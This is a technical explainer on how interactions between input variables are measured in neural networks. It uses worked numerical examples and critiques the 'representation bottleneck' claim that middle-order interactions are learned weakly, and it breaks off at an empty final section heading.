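# Which orders of feature interaction neural networks fail to learn

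## How an interaction between inputs is measured in a neural network

A neural network's output depends on combinations of inputs as well as on each input alone. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) reported that deep neural networks (DNNs) learn some combinations much more readily than others. In their experiments, two inputs affected each other's influence strongly when very few or nearly all of the other inputs were present, and weakly when about half were. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) extended the claim to vision transformers, language models and networks that classify three-dimensional shapes, and called the pattern universal.

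An interaction is the part of the output that appears only when inputs occur together. In a face-recognition network, if the mouth region adds 0.1 more to the score when the nose region is also visible, then the mouth and nose interact with a strength of 0.1. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the sentence "sit down and take it easy", in which "take", "it" and "easy" mean "calm down" only when they appear together. Hiding any of the three words removes their joint contribution to the output.

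A network computes its output from the input and a large set of adjustable parameters, W. These start at random values, and training usually adjusts them by gradient descent. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the errors with a loss function L, and computes the gradient ∂L/∂W, the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, using the update ΔW = −η ∂L/∂W, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. For example, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used η = 0.01 and batches of 128 examples in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*. If the loss on an example depends on the parameters only through an output score v, then by the chain rule the update is −η (∂L/∂v)(∂v/∂W). When v is a sum of interactions, the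 update is therefore also a sum, with one term for each interaction. Deng and colleagues compare the sizes of these terms to explain why networks learn middle-order interactions weakly.

### Masking and the output score

To measure the contribution of one part of an input, researchers compare the network's output with and without that part. They first divide the input into n *input variables*, such as patches of an image, words of a sentence or columns of a table. For images, they usually use patches instead of pixels because a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, far too many to study in combination.

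Most networks require all n variables as input, so the researcher cannot remove one and instead *masks* it by overwriting it with a fixed *baseline value* that stands for its absence. In 2021 Deng and colleagues used the mean pixel value over the dataset as the baseline for an image patch, and the column mean for a variable in a table. For any set S of variables, v(S) is the output score when the variables in S keep their values and all the others are masked. If N is the full set of variables, v(N) is the score on the intact input, and v(∅) is the score when every variable is masked.

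The score has to be a single number. A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and Deng and colleagues converted the probability p of the correct class to log odds, log(p/(1−p)). Log odds are 0 at p = 0.5, about 3 at p = 0.95 and about −3 at p = 0.05, and have no upper or lower limit. They also suit the purpose because the contributions of two pieces of evidence add up when the evidence is independent given the class. The definition allows any scalar output. The 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues lists the loss and the raw class score as alternatives, but adopts log odds because the 2021 paper had done so.

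### Two measures of interaction

The first measure takes a pair of variables, i and j, and a *context* S, which is the set of other variables left unmasked:

Δv(i,j,S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

Δv is what i adds when j is present, v(S with i and j) − v(S with j), minus what i adds when j is absent, v(S with i) − v(S). A positive value means that the two variables reinforce each other, and a negative value means that they overlap or conflict. Averaging Δv over contexts of each size, and then over the sizes, gives the Shapley interaction index, a measure from cooperative game theory. Deng and colleagues skip the second average and keep a separate value for each context size, which is one meaning of the "order" of an interaction.

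The second measure assigns a number to a whole set of variables. This *AND interaction*, which game theorists know as the Harsanyi dividend, is an alternating sum over all the subsets T of S, where |S| is the number of variables in S:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

For a single variable, the measure reduces to v(i) − v(∅), and for a pair, to Δv in an empty context. For larger sets, it subtracts everything that smaller subsets account for, leaving only the effect of having all the members together.

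### A worked example

Suppose a face detector receives three patches, showing the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Each patch can be masked or left visible, so there are eight combinations. The numbers in the second column below are invented, and the rest are calculated from them.

| Patches kept | v, in log odds | AND interaction of this set | Probability | AND interaction, in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
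| none | −3 | – | 0.05 | – |
| eyes | −1 | +2 | 0.27 | +0.22 |
| nose | −2 | +1 | 0.12 | +0.07 |
| mouth | −2 | +1 | 0.12 | +0.07 |
| eyes, nose | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.16 |
| eyes, mouth | 2 | +2 | 0.88 | +0.54 |
| nose, mouth | −2 | −1 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| all three | 3 | +1 | 0.95 | −0.09 |

The AND interaction between eyes and mouth is 2 − (−1) − (−2) + (−3) = 2. The interaction among all three patches is a sum of eight terms, 3 − 0 − 2 − (−2) + (−1) + (−2) + (−2) − (−3) = 1. The third column adds up to 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 6, which is the difference between v(N) = 3 and v(∅) = −3.

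The example also shows how the two measures are related. Eyes and nose have no interaction while the mouth is masked, but with the mouth in the context, Δv is 3 − 2 − (−2) + (−2) = 1, which is the three-way AND interaction. In general, Δv(i,j,S) is the sum of the AND interactions of all sets formed by adding i and j to a subset of S. A pair's interaction measured in a large context therefore includes effects from sets of many sizes.

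Either nose or mouth alone raises the score by 1, and both together also raise it by 1. Describing this with AND interactions takes three numbers (+1, +1 and −1), but it takes only one *OR interaction*, an effect that appears when at least one variable in a set is present. OR interactions are computed with the same alternating sum, but with masked and unmasked variables swapped and the sign reversed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which applies the method to language models, therefore treats an OR interaction as a special kind of AND interaction. To use both kinds at once, Ren and colleagues split the score v into two parts, compute AND interactions from one and OR interactions from the other, and look for the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute effects. In the table, treating nose and mouth as an OR interaction lowers this sum from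 8 to 6.

The sums are correct for every masked version of the input as well as the intact one. For any set S, v(S) equals v(∅) plus the AND interactions of all non-empty sets inside S and the OR interactions of all sets that share a member with S. To prove the AND part, we expand the sum of I(T) over every T inside S. Each v(L) for a smaller set L appears as often with a plus sign as with a minus sign and cancels, which leaves v(S).

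The formula converts any table of 2^n numbers, even random ones, into 2^n interactions that reproduce the table exactly. An exact match with the network's outputs therefore does not guarantee that the interactions describe its reasoning faithfully, although several papers from this research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University present it as a guarantee. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) concedes that any split of v into an AND part and an OR part matches all the outputs, so the match cannot determine which interactions the network really encodes.

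The finding that few interactions are needed is better evidence, because many could have been needed. In the networks that Ren, Li and colleagues examined, 10 to 100 AND interactions were usually enough to approximate the output on all masked versions of an input. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) proved in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that only a few interactions can be large if the network meets certain conditions. One condition rules out interactions above some maximum size. The others require that the network's confidence rises on average as masking is removed and does not collapse on masked inputs, though one might doubt that networks behave this well on such inputs.

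Noise also limits the AND measure. The 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues shows that if each v(T) carries an independent random error of variance σ², the AND interaction of k variables has an error of variance 2^k σ². With ten variables, the typical error is 32 times that of a single output. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) fits an explicit noise term for this reason. A single Δv has four terms whatever the context, so its error does not grow with the number of variables.

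### No interaction without a choice of scale

A score v(S) contains no interactions if it is a constant plus a fixed weight for each variable in S. Variable i then adds the same amount whether or not j is present, so Δv is zero in every context, and every AND interaction of two or more variables is also zero.

That holds only on the scale where the weights add. In the table, eyes and nose contribute additively to the log odds and have an interaction of 0. The last two columns express the same eight outputs as probabilities, and there the pair has an interaction of +0.16. The three-way interaction changes from +1 to −0.09, because the probability is already 0.88 with eyes and mouth and has little room left to rise. Both scales are valid, so a claim that the network has learned an interaction is incomplete unless it specifies which output v stands for. Findings about which interactions are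 weak depend on the same choice.

### What masking does to the score

A photograph with half its patches painted grey looks unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so v(S) may reflect the network's response to the grey squares as much as its response to the remaining patches. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studies this distortion, known as missingness bias. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) notes that residual networks (ResNets), a common type of image classifier, tend to classify images with random squares missing as mazes or crosswords. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor" but relabels "healthy" when irrelevant regions are masked, even though the tumour is still visible.

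Sridhar and colleagues also report that the bias is strongly correlated with the share of the input that is masked. This matters for any curve that plots interaction against context size, since context size determines that share. Suppose masking shifts the score by h(k), which depends only on the number k of variables kept. Then Δv in a context of m variables includes an extra term, h(m+2) − 2h(m+1) + h(m). This term is zero where h is linear, but where h curves it adds a spurious interaction to every pair, which is largest where h curves most sharply.

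Averaged baselines are the simplest answer. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), from the same research group, tested them by masking random squares in 20 handwritten digits and 20 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. It measured how much AND interaction survived or newly appeared, relative to the original image and after subtracting what white noise produces. Lower scores are better. On the digits, average values scored 0.30 and zeros 1.17. On CIFAR-10, averages scored 0.80, worse than zeros (0.66) or blurring (0.73). The 2021 claim about weak middle orders relies on average baselines, and CIFAR-10 is one of the datasets behind it.

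A poor baseline adds noise and can also shift apparent interaction strength from large sets of variables to small ones. Ren and colleagues give the example of w(x − 2)(y − 3) at x = 3, y = 4. With baselines of 2 for x and 3 for y, masking either variable brings the function to zero, and the only interaction is between the pair, with size w. With both baselines at 1, the same function yields a constant of 2w, single effects of −4w and −3w, and a pair interaction of 6w. They also prove more generally that wrong baselines can break one interaction among many variables into an exponential number of interactions among fewer variables.

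Their remedy is to learn the baselines by searching for values that leave as few large interactions as possible. On synthetic functions with known answers, the search found the right value about 98% of the time, but real images have no known answer to check against. In practice the search penalises effects that involve few variables, so it is circular to treat the resulting baselines as neutral when measuring how strong those effects are. Ren, Li and colleagues, who let learned baselines move only slightly from the average, call the definition of an optimal baseline an open problem.

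In their 2024 paper, Ren and colleagues mask inside the network instead. For images, they set patches to zero on the feature map from an early layer, after the first or second ReLU, an operation that turns negative values into zeros. The next layer therefore often receives zeros even without masking. But a solid block of zeros may still be unusual, and the 2022 version of *Towards Improved Input Masking* warns that zero-filled regions can distort the natural distribution of a layer's activations. Each point on a feature map also depends on neighbouring pixels, so traces of a masked patch can remain in the points around it.

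Vision transformers allow a cleaner way to remove inputs, because they process an image as a list of patches and can run on a shorter list. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples of masked images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies but transformers classify correctly once the masked patches are dropped. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 can't drop patches this way, and even for a transformer, a partial image is unlike the complete images it was trained on. Deng and colleagues included five vision transformers in their 2025 experiments, but their definition of v(S) still replaces masked variables with a baseline, typically the mean.

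## Three meanings of the order of an interaction

Researchers use the "order" of an interaction to mean three different counts. *Context order* is the number of other variables left unmasked while a pair's interaction is measured. *Set order* is the number of variables in a set that has a joint effect. *Degree* is the number of variables multiplied together in one term of an algebraic expansion. A function can be high on one count and low on another. The claim that networks learn middle orders weakly is about context order.

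### Context order

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, proposed averaging a pair's interaction over all contexts of the same size:

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) = the average of Δv(i,j,S) over all sets S of m variables other than i and j

The order m runs from 0, when everything outside the pair is masked, to n−2, when all of it is visible. There are C(n−2, m) ways to choose a context of size m. In the face detector of the previous section, the eyes and mouth have an interaction of 2 when the nose is masked and 3 when it is visible. Each size has only one context, so I⁽⁰⁾ = 2 and I⁽¹⁾ = 3.

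To describe a whole network, Deng and colleagues take the absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) and average it over pairs and examples. They then divide by the mean over all orders to get the interaction strength J(m). If interactions are equally strong at every order, J(m) = 1 for all m. They take the absolute value after averaging over contexts, so a pair's positive interactions in some contexts can cancel its negative interactions in others.

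Low, middle and high context orders describe the same pair of variables in contexts of different sizes, as the 2025 paper by Deng and colleagues explains. They do not sort pairs into simple and complex ones. The 2021 paper less precisely describes high orders as complex interactions in which more than 0.9n variables participate. Being in the context only means that a variable is visible, and it may have no effect on the pair. *MogaNet* (2022), which uses the measure to design image-recognition networks, correctly defines order as the scale of the context. It also says that middle orders encode "discriminative high-level representations", which would need separate evidence.

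The interactions at all context orders add up to the network's output:

v(N) = v(∅) + Σᵢ [v(i) − v(∅)] + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₘ w(m) I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j), where w(m) = (n−1−m) / (n(n−1))

The sum counts every pair twice, once as (i,j) and once as (j,i). The weights can be derived from a(k), the average score over all sets of k variables. Averaged over pairs, I⁽ᵐ⁾ equals a(m+2) − 2a(m+1) + a(m), which is the change in the slope of a from one step to the next. This change carries through the remaining n−1−m steps up to the full input, so it adds n−1−m times its size to v(N). Dividing n−1−m by the number of ordered pairs, n(n−1), gives w(m).

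In the face detector, w(0) is 1/3 and w(1) is 1/6. At order 0, the three pairs have interactions of 0, 2 and −1, which contribute 2/3 to the output. At order 1, they have interactions of 1, 3 and 0, which contribute 4/3. Adding the 4 from the single patches gives the required total of 6.

The weights fall steadily as m rises, from 1/n at the lowest order to 1/(n(n−1)) at the highest. Deng and colleagues divided images into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, so n is 256, and an interaction at order 0 counts 255 times as much as an equally strong one at order 254. A J(m) curve that is equally high at both ends therefore does not mean that both ends contribute equally to the output.

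Deng and colleagues call the combined interaction at each order a "microscopic reasoning component" of the prediction, which is a stronger claim than the derivation supports. The combined interaction depends only on a(k), the average score as more of the input becomes visible, and two networks that reason differently can have the same a(k). The decomposition also reproduces only the score on the intact input, whereas the AND interactions reproduce the score on every masked version.

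### Set order

The set order of an AND interaction I(T) is |T|, the number of variables in T. The score v(S) on a masked input is the sum of I(T) over all subsets T of S, so we can split it by set order without choosing a context size.

*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) lists a property that makes this count natural. If a function adds c to the score when all the variables in T are present, and adds nothing otherwise, then I(T) = c and every other AND interaction is zero. A rule that needs five variables therefore appears only at set order five.

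The count is less natural for other kinds of rule. An OR interaction among s variables has set order s, but expressing it with AND interactions requires one for every non-empty subset of those variables, with an effect of +1 for subsets of odd size and −1 for subsets of even size. The face detector's "nose or mouth" rule is therefore one OR interaction of order 2, or several AND interactions of orders 1 and 2. Two papers can therefore report different distributions of set order for the same network if only one allows OR interactions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), for example, fits both kinds to language models.

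### Degree

Degree comes from the mathematics of functions on bits. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves that every such function is a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way. For the masked scores, the expansion is

v(S) = Σ_T c(T) (−1)^|S∩T|

where c(T) is the average of v(S)(−1)^|S∩T| over all 2^n sets S. The factor (−1)^|S∩T| is the parity of T. It equals +1 if an even number of the variables in T are present and −1 if an odd number are. The degree of a term is |T|, and the degree of the whole function is the largest |T| with a non-zero coefficient. The weight at degree k is the sum of c(T)² over all sets of k variables. It tells us how much of the function's variation comes from terms of that degree.

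*SPEX* (2025), a method for explaining language models, applies this expansion to prompts with some words masked. It calls a score function "low degree" if its large coefficients belong to small sets. Theorists who study learning usually apply the same formula to the task instead. Their bits are the input values, which vary from one example to the next, whereas the bits in v(S) indicate which parts of a single example are visible. A network's score on one masked sentence may therefore have a low degree even if its training task has a high one.

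Parities and AND interactions are two ways of writing the same function, and a simple formula converts one into the other:

I(S) = (−2)^|S| × the sum of c(T) over all sets T that contain S

*ProxySPEX* (2025) notes that converting a parity of T to AND terms brings in every subset of T. One parity of degree 10 thus becomes 1,024 AND terms, counting the constant. Conversely, an AND of s variables becomes 2^s parities with coefficients of equal size. The largest set order in a function always equals its degree, but below that maximum the distributions over set order and degree can differ considerably. An AND of ten variables has a set order of 10, but only 1/1,024 of its weight is at degree 10, while about a quarter is at degree 5.

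### From sets to contexts

Any AND interaction that includes both i and j can affect their measured interaction. As the previous section explained, Δv(i,j,S) is the sum of I(T ∪ {i,j}) over every T inside the context S. To average over contexts of size m, we multiply each term by the chance that a random context contains all of T. If T has t variables, it is one of C(n−2, t) sets of that size, and C(m, t) of them fit inside any given context. So

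I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) = Σ_T [C(m, t) / C(n−2, t)] × I(T ∪ {i,j})

Zhang, Li and colleagues published an equivalent formula in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (2020). Deng and colleagues give the relation only for the sum over all context orders, so their version does not show how the makeup of I⁽ᵐ⁾ changes with m.

With 256 patches, each pair i, j has 254 possible context patches. At the middle order, m = 127, an AND interaction between i, j and one other patch has a coefficient of 1/2, which falls to about 1/8 with three other patches and below 1/1,000 with ten. The ten-patch coefficient rises to about 1/3 at m = 229, and at m = 254 every coefficient is 1. Low context orders therefore measure only small sets, while high context orders measure small and large sets together, so a large value at high m could come entirely from pairs and triples.

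In their 2020 note, Zhang and colleagues call I⁽ᵐ⁾ a "mixture" of interactions of different orders. They also define a purified version, which averages the AND interactions of i, j and exactly m other variables. Measuring the purified version would have tied the result to set order, but Deng and colleagues measured the mixture.

The coefficient C(m, t)/C(n−2, t) is zero until the context is large enough to hold T, and then rises to 1. The contribution of a single AND interaction therefore never shrinks as the context grows. If all the AND interactions that include a given pair have the same sign, the size of I⁽ᵐ⁾ can't fall either. So J(m) can dip in the middle only if some pairs have AND interactions of opposite signs that partly cancel.

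The dropout paper assumes the reverse. Dropout randomly switches off units in a network during training, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this weakens interactions because fewer units remain in the context. To reach this conclusion, they assume that most of the terms, grouped by set size, have the same sign. To the extent that this is true, interactions can only grow with context order. The paper applies the assumption to units inside a network, so it does not directly contradict the later results on image patches, but the two claims could not both hold for the same pairs of variables.

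Cancellation can produce a dip in two quite different ways (the examples are worked here). Suppose i and j have an AND interaction of 4, and i, j and a third variable k have one of −8. In each single context the pair's interaction is either +4, if k is masked, or −4, if k is visible. The average over contexts is

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) = 4 − 8m/(n−2)

which is 4 at the lowest order, 0 halfway and −4 at the highest. The absolute value forms a V, as in the reported bottleneck, even though i and j interact at full strength in every context. These numbers describe the parity of three variables.

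Suppose instead that the score rises by 1 when at least one of the n variables is present and by another 1 when all of them are. The first rule gives every pair an interaction of −1 in the empty context, where the second variable adds nothing to the first. The second rule gives every pair an interaction of +1 in the full context. The curve again has two high ends and a low middle, but here the middle is low because no pair interacts in any context between the two. I⁽ᵐ⁾ averages over contexts before the absolute value is taken, so a low value can mean either that the interaction is absent or that it changes sign across contexts and cancels out.

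The formula also limits the shapes that small sets can produce. If a function has no AND interaction above three variables, I⁽ᵐ⁾ is a straight line in m for each pair. The absolute value of a straight line can be flat, sloping or V-shaped, but neither it nor an average of such curves can peak in the middle. A network that uses only pairs and triples can therefore show a middle-order bottleneck, but a peak in the middle requires some interactions among four or more variables.

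### Four test functions

Four simple functions show how far the three counts can differ. The calculations, done for this report, use n = 9, so context order runs from 0 to 7. The parity function takes the values +1 and −1, and the others take 0 and 1. The last column gives shares of the weight, excluding the constant term.

| Function | Context order | Set order | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone pair: both of two chosen variables are present | 1 at every m for that pair, 0 for other pairs | 2 only | 67% at degree 1, 33% at degree 2 |
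| AND of all nine variables | 1 at m = 7, 0 elsewhere | 9 only | degrees 1 to 9, about half at 4 and 5 |
| Parity of all nine variables | 4 in size at every m | every order from 1 to 9 | 9 only |
| At least five of nine present | +1 at m = 3, −1 at m = 4, 0 elsewhere | every order from 5 to 9 | 67% at degree 1, the rest at 3, 5, 7 and 9 |

**A lone pair.** The two variables add 1 to the score whenever both are present, and no other variable matters. T is empty, so the coefficient in the formula is 1 at every m and the curve is flat. This is about the simplest interaction possible, yet it is equally strong at every context order.

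In **an AND of all n variables**, the interaction between any two variables appears only when the other n−2 are all present. Here a high context order does mean that many variables take part, as the 2021 paper suggests. However, most of the function lies at middle degrees.

**Full parity.** The score is v(S) = (−1)^|S|, so it changes sign each time a variable is added. It has a single coefficient, at degree n. Its AND interactions are I(S) = (−2)^|S|, which are non-zero at every set order and double in size with each added variable. Adding either i or j alone changes the score's sign, and adding both restores it. Δv is therefore four times the score of the context, and I⁽ᵐ⁾ = 4(−1)^m, which has size 4 at every context order.

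J(m) removes the scale and the sign, so it equals 1 at every order for both full parity and the lone pair. But parities over many bits are a standard example of functions that are hard to learn with gradient descent, while a pair is easy. We therefore can't determine from the J(m) curve alone whether a network has learned something simple or something very hard.

**At least k of n.** The score is 1 if k or more variables are present and 0 otherwise. With k−2 variables in the context, adding both i and j reaches the threshold but adding only one does not, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. With k−1 in the context, adding either one is enough, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. In a smaller context, adding both still does not reach the threshold, and in a larger one the score is already 1, so the interaction is 0. If k is a little over half of n, the function is a majority vote,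 and all of its nonzero interactions are at the two context orders nearest the middle.

The majority function looks complicated when written as AND interactions. If a majority requires k variables, a set of s variables has an effect of (−1)^(s−k) C(s−1, k−1) when s is at least k, and no effect otherwise. For five of nine, the effect is +1 for each set of five, −5 for each set of six, +15 for each set of seven, −35 for each set of eight, and +70 for the set of all nine. These 256 non-zero interactions almost completely cancel, summing to 1.

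The majority function looks much simpler when written in parities. O'Donnell writes the majority of three bits as ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃, where each bit is +1 or −1, so three-quarters of the weight is at degree 1 and a quarter is at degree 3. As the number of bits grows, the share at degree 1 approaches 2/π, about 64%. *Linear Sketching over F₂* (2016) gives the standard estimate that the weight at higher odd degrees k falls roughly in proportion to k^(−3/2).

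Other weighted votes are similar. A linear threshold function multiplies each bit by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total passes a cutoff. Fang and Wang (2026), in *A Two-regime Khintchine Inequality and an Improved Bound*, proved that every such function has at least 55.1% of its Fourier weight at degrees 0 and 1. The conjecture that the true minimum is 2/π (about 63.7%) remains open.

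Majority is also easy to learn, because a linear model can represent it. With nine voters, a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get the log odds of its answer, could give a yes majority log odds of 4(k − 4.5), where k is now the number of yes votes. Its probability is 12% with four yes votes and 88% with five, so it always gets the majority right. If all nine voters say yes and a masked vote counts as no, each unmasked vote adds 4 to the log odds however many others are unmasked, so Δv is zero for every pair in every context.

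On the probability scale, the same model has interactions of about +0.64 at m = 3 and −0.64 at m = 4. They are +0.11 and −0.11 at the orders on either side, and below 0.01 in size everywhere else. The model therefore appears to specialise in middle-order interactions if we choose probability as the output, but it has no interactions at all if we choose log odds, as Deng and colleagues do, although it has learned the concept perfectly. A network can thus learn majority-like concepts well and still have a log-odds curve that is low at the middle orders.

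J(m) does not identify such cases because it divides by the average interaction strength. For an exactly linear model, J(m) is zero divided by zero. For a nearly linear model, the division rescales the small remaining interactions to an average of 1, so the curve can show a pronounced bottleneck in interactions that hardly affect the output.

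## The evidence that middle orders are weak

The evidence that middle orders are weak comes from measuring J(m), the interaction strength defined in the previous section. J(m) is A(m), the average absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) over pairs and examples, divided by the mean of A over all orders. It therefore measures how strong interactions of each order are relative to the average across orders, not their absolute strength.

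### Photographs and tables

In 2021, Deng and colleagues measured J(m) in six convolutional image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-16, and ResNets with 18, 20, 50 and 56 layers. They used photographs from CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. With 256 patches per image, each patch covers 14 by 14 pixels of an ImageNet photograph at the usual size, but only 2 by 2 pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph, which is 32 pixels wide.

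There are too many contexts of 128 patches to average over all of them, so the study used a sample. For each network, it took 50 images that the network had classified correctly, 200 pairs of patches in each image, and 13 orders from zero to the maximum. At each order, it drew 100 random contexts for each pair. Computing a single Δv requires four masked images, so one curve can take up to 52 million runs of the network.

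They also tested fully connected networks with five and eight layers on two tables, one with 12 columns of census data for predicting income and the other with 10 columns for detecting commercials in television news. With so few variables, they could include every pair.

The curves all had the same general shape. J(m) was usually high when m was below 0.1n or above 0.9n, and low when m was near 0.5n. High orders were stronger on the tables than on the photographs. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because classifying tabular data depends more on high-order interactions. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 had the dip at each of several points measured during training. Dividing by the average separately for each image, so that images with large interactions could not dominate, changed little. The paper plots J(m) but does not tabulate it or state the depth of the dip in the text. The work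 was presented as a talk in 2022 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main conferences in machine learning.

The image curves cover only a small part of what a network computes. Deng and colleagues sampled only pairs within two patches of each other, because networks usually encode stronger interactions between neighbours. An image with 256 patches has 32,640 pairs, most of them more than two patches apart. They also left out every image that the network misclassified, although a missing interaction would matter most in those images.

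Repeated estimates of J(m) differed by less than 5% with 100 sampled contexts per pair, and by less than 10% with 200 sampled pairs per image. However, a repeatable estimate can still be biased. Suppose a pair's interaction varies between contexts but averages zero. The mean of 100 sampled contexts will miss zero by about a tenth of the typical variation, sometimes above and sometimes below. Taking absolute values makes these errors positive, so they no longer cancel between pairs. Adding more pairs makes the estimate more repeatable but doesn't reduce this bias. The true curves may therefore dip further than the published ones.

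### Transformers, three-dimensional shapes and text

In December 2025, Deng and colleagues added GoogLeNet to the convolutional networks and measured three further families of classifiers.

| Input | Networks | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | vision transformers: ViT, DeiT, PVT, TNT, Swin | Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet |
| Points on the surface of a 3D shape | DGCNN, GCNN, PointConv, PointNet, PointNet++ | ModelNet10, ShapeNet |
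| Text | BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet, ALBERT | SST-2 (sentiment), AG News (topic), CoLA (grammatical acceptability) |

They report the dip in all 32 combinations. The networks tested include convolutional networks, which begin with small neighbourhoods of pixels, and transformers, which can combine distant patches in their first layer. If both have weak middle orders, the restriction of early layers to small neighbourhoods cannot be the only cause.

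The text results are harder to interpret. In an eight-word sentence, context order runs only from 0 to 6, so a "low" order and a "middle" order may differ by two words. Masking also distorts a sentence more than a photograph, since removing "not" can reverse the sentence's meaning, while masking a patch of sky doesn't affect the photograph's subject.

The 2025 paper also tracks J(m) through training. The dip is visible by epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and remains stable until the end. Deng and colleagues conclude that the dip is an intrinsic property of how networks learn. That conclusion depends on the curve's shape before training, but the earliest point they mention is epoch 10.

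All the networks in both papers are classifiers, and the text models date from 2018 and 2019. Neither paper measures a network that generates text, images or speech, or one that learns to act by trial and error. The studies of larger language models mentioned in earlier sections do not supply these measurements, because they use AND and OR interactions and count them by set order. The 2025 paper's claim that the pattern is universal is therefore premature.

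### Measurements by other groups

*Discovering the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks from Multi-order Interactions* (2022) independently repeats the photograph measurements, using code released by Deng and colleagues, on a ResNet-50 and on MLP-Mixer, an image classifier that uses neither convolution nor attention. The dip appears again, but it is already present at epoch 0, before any training, and training changes the curve little. The paper also disputes the gradient argument for the dip, which the next section covers.

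Its main topic is graph neural networks, which process objects linked in a graph, such as the atoms of a molecule. Each object is a node, and each layer updates every node's state using the states of the nodes linked to it. Data in physics and biochemistry often consist only of positions, so the researcher has to decide which nodes to link. Two common choices are to link each node to its nearest neighbours or to all other nodes.

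In these graph networks, J(m) can peak at middle orders instead of dipping, depending on how the researcher built the graph. The order at which interactions are strongest therefore depends partly on design, not only on learning. Using a graph is not enough to remove the dip, however. DGCNN, one of the point-cloud networks in the 2025 study, also links points into a graph and still shows the dip.

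Radar images provide a second exception. In *Analytical Interpretation of the Gap of CNN's Cognition between SAR and Optical*, Feng, Ji and colleagues compared photographs from ImageNet with synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which a moving radar builds up from its echoes. The radar images came from MSTAR, a collection of images of ten types of ground vehicle. The researchers measured AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on 50 images from each collection, five from each of ten classes, with 81 patches per image and 50 contexts per pair and order.

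On photographs, all four networks had strong low and high orders and weak middle ones, which agrees with the original result. On radar images the pattern reversed, and the middle orders were strongest. Feng and colleagues suggest that the backgrounds explain the difference. A network can identify the subject of a photograph from a few patches of background, since waves suggest a whale rather than a lion. A vehicle in a radar image has a plain background, so the network cannot recognise the vehicle until enough of it is visible.

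The radar study's curves are hard to compare with the others. Its highest order is 0.9n, where the high end of the original curves begins. It also does not specify whether the output score is a probability or log odds, and the previous section showed that a network can have a middle peak on one scale and no interactions on the other. But the choice of scale cannot explain the contrast by itself if the same scale produced a dip on photographs.

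The formula for J(m) in the radar study also omits the absolute value. If Feng and colleagues computed it that way, positive and negative interactions from different pairs cancelled out, and the curve mainly shows where the average score bends as more patches appear. Even then, if the classifiers used only interactions among two or three patches, J(m) would be a straight line, with no peak in the middle. Unless sampling error created the peak, the classifiers must respond to combinations of at least four patches.

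### Do people use the middle orders?

In 2021 Deng and colleagues described the dip as a gap between networks and people. They wrote that people learn little from a few scattered patches of an image, and little from an extra patch when nearly everything is already visible. With about half the patches, they wrote, people can extract a great deal of information, while the network extracts little. The paper illustrates this with a picture of a horse, and their conference slides use a similar diagram, but neither includes any measurements of people.

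In the radar study, Feng and colleagues masked 10% to 90% of each image, in steps of 10%, and asked 20 people to rate from 0 to 10 how confident they were that a specific object was present. They then calculated how much the average rating rose from each level of visibility to the next. The increase peaked sharply, at a lower level of visibility for photographs than for radar images. They concluded that the networks resemble people on radar images but not on photographs.

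That comparison is between two different quantities. The human curve is a *first difference*, the extra confidence gained from revealing more of the image, while an interaction is a *second difference*, the change in what one patch adds when another patch appears. The two can have opposite shapes. Suppose the average ratings at seven successive levels of visibility were 1, 1, 2, 5, 8, 9 and 9. The first differences would be 0, 1, 3, 3, 1 and 0, which peak in the middle. The second differences would be 1, 2, 0, −2 and −1, and the middle one is zero. Someone whose confidence rises fastest at the halfway point would therefore have a dip there if we measured interactions instead.

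The description in the 2021 paper has the same problem, since "new information from an additional patch" is also a first difference. To compare people with networks, an experimenter would have to show people four versions of the same background patches: with both patches of a pair, with each one alone, and with neither. The experimenter would also have to keep viewers from remembering earlier versions, for example by showing each version to different people. No such data appear to exist. The human ratings support the ordinary observation that recognition often comes suddenly once enough of a picture is visible, but they do not show that people rely on middle-order interactions.

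### A random function also has weak middle orders

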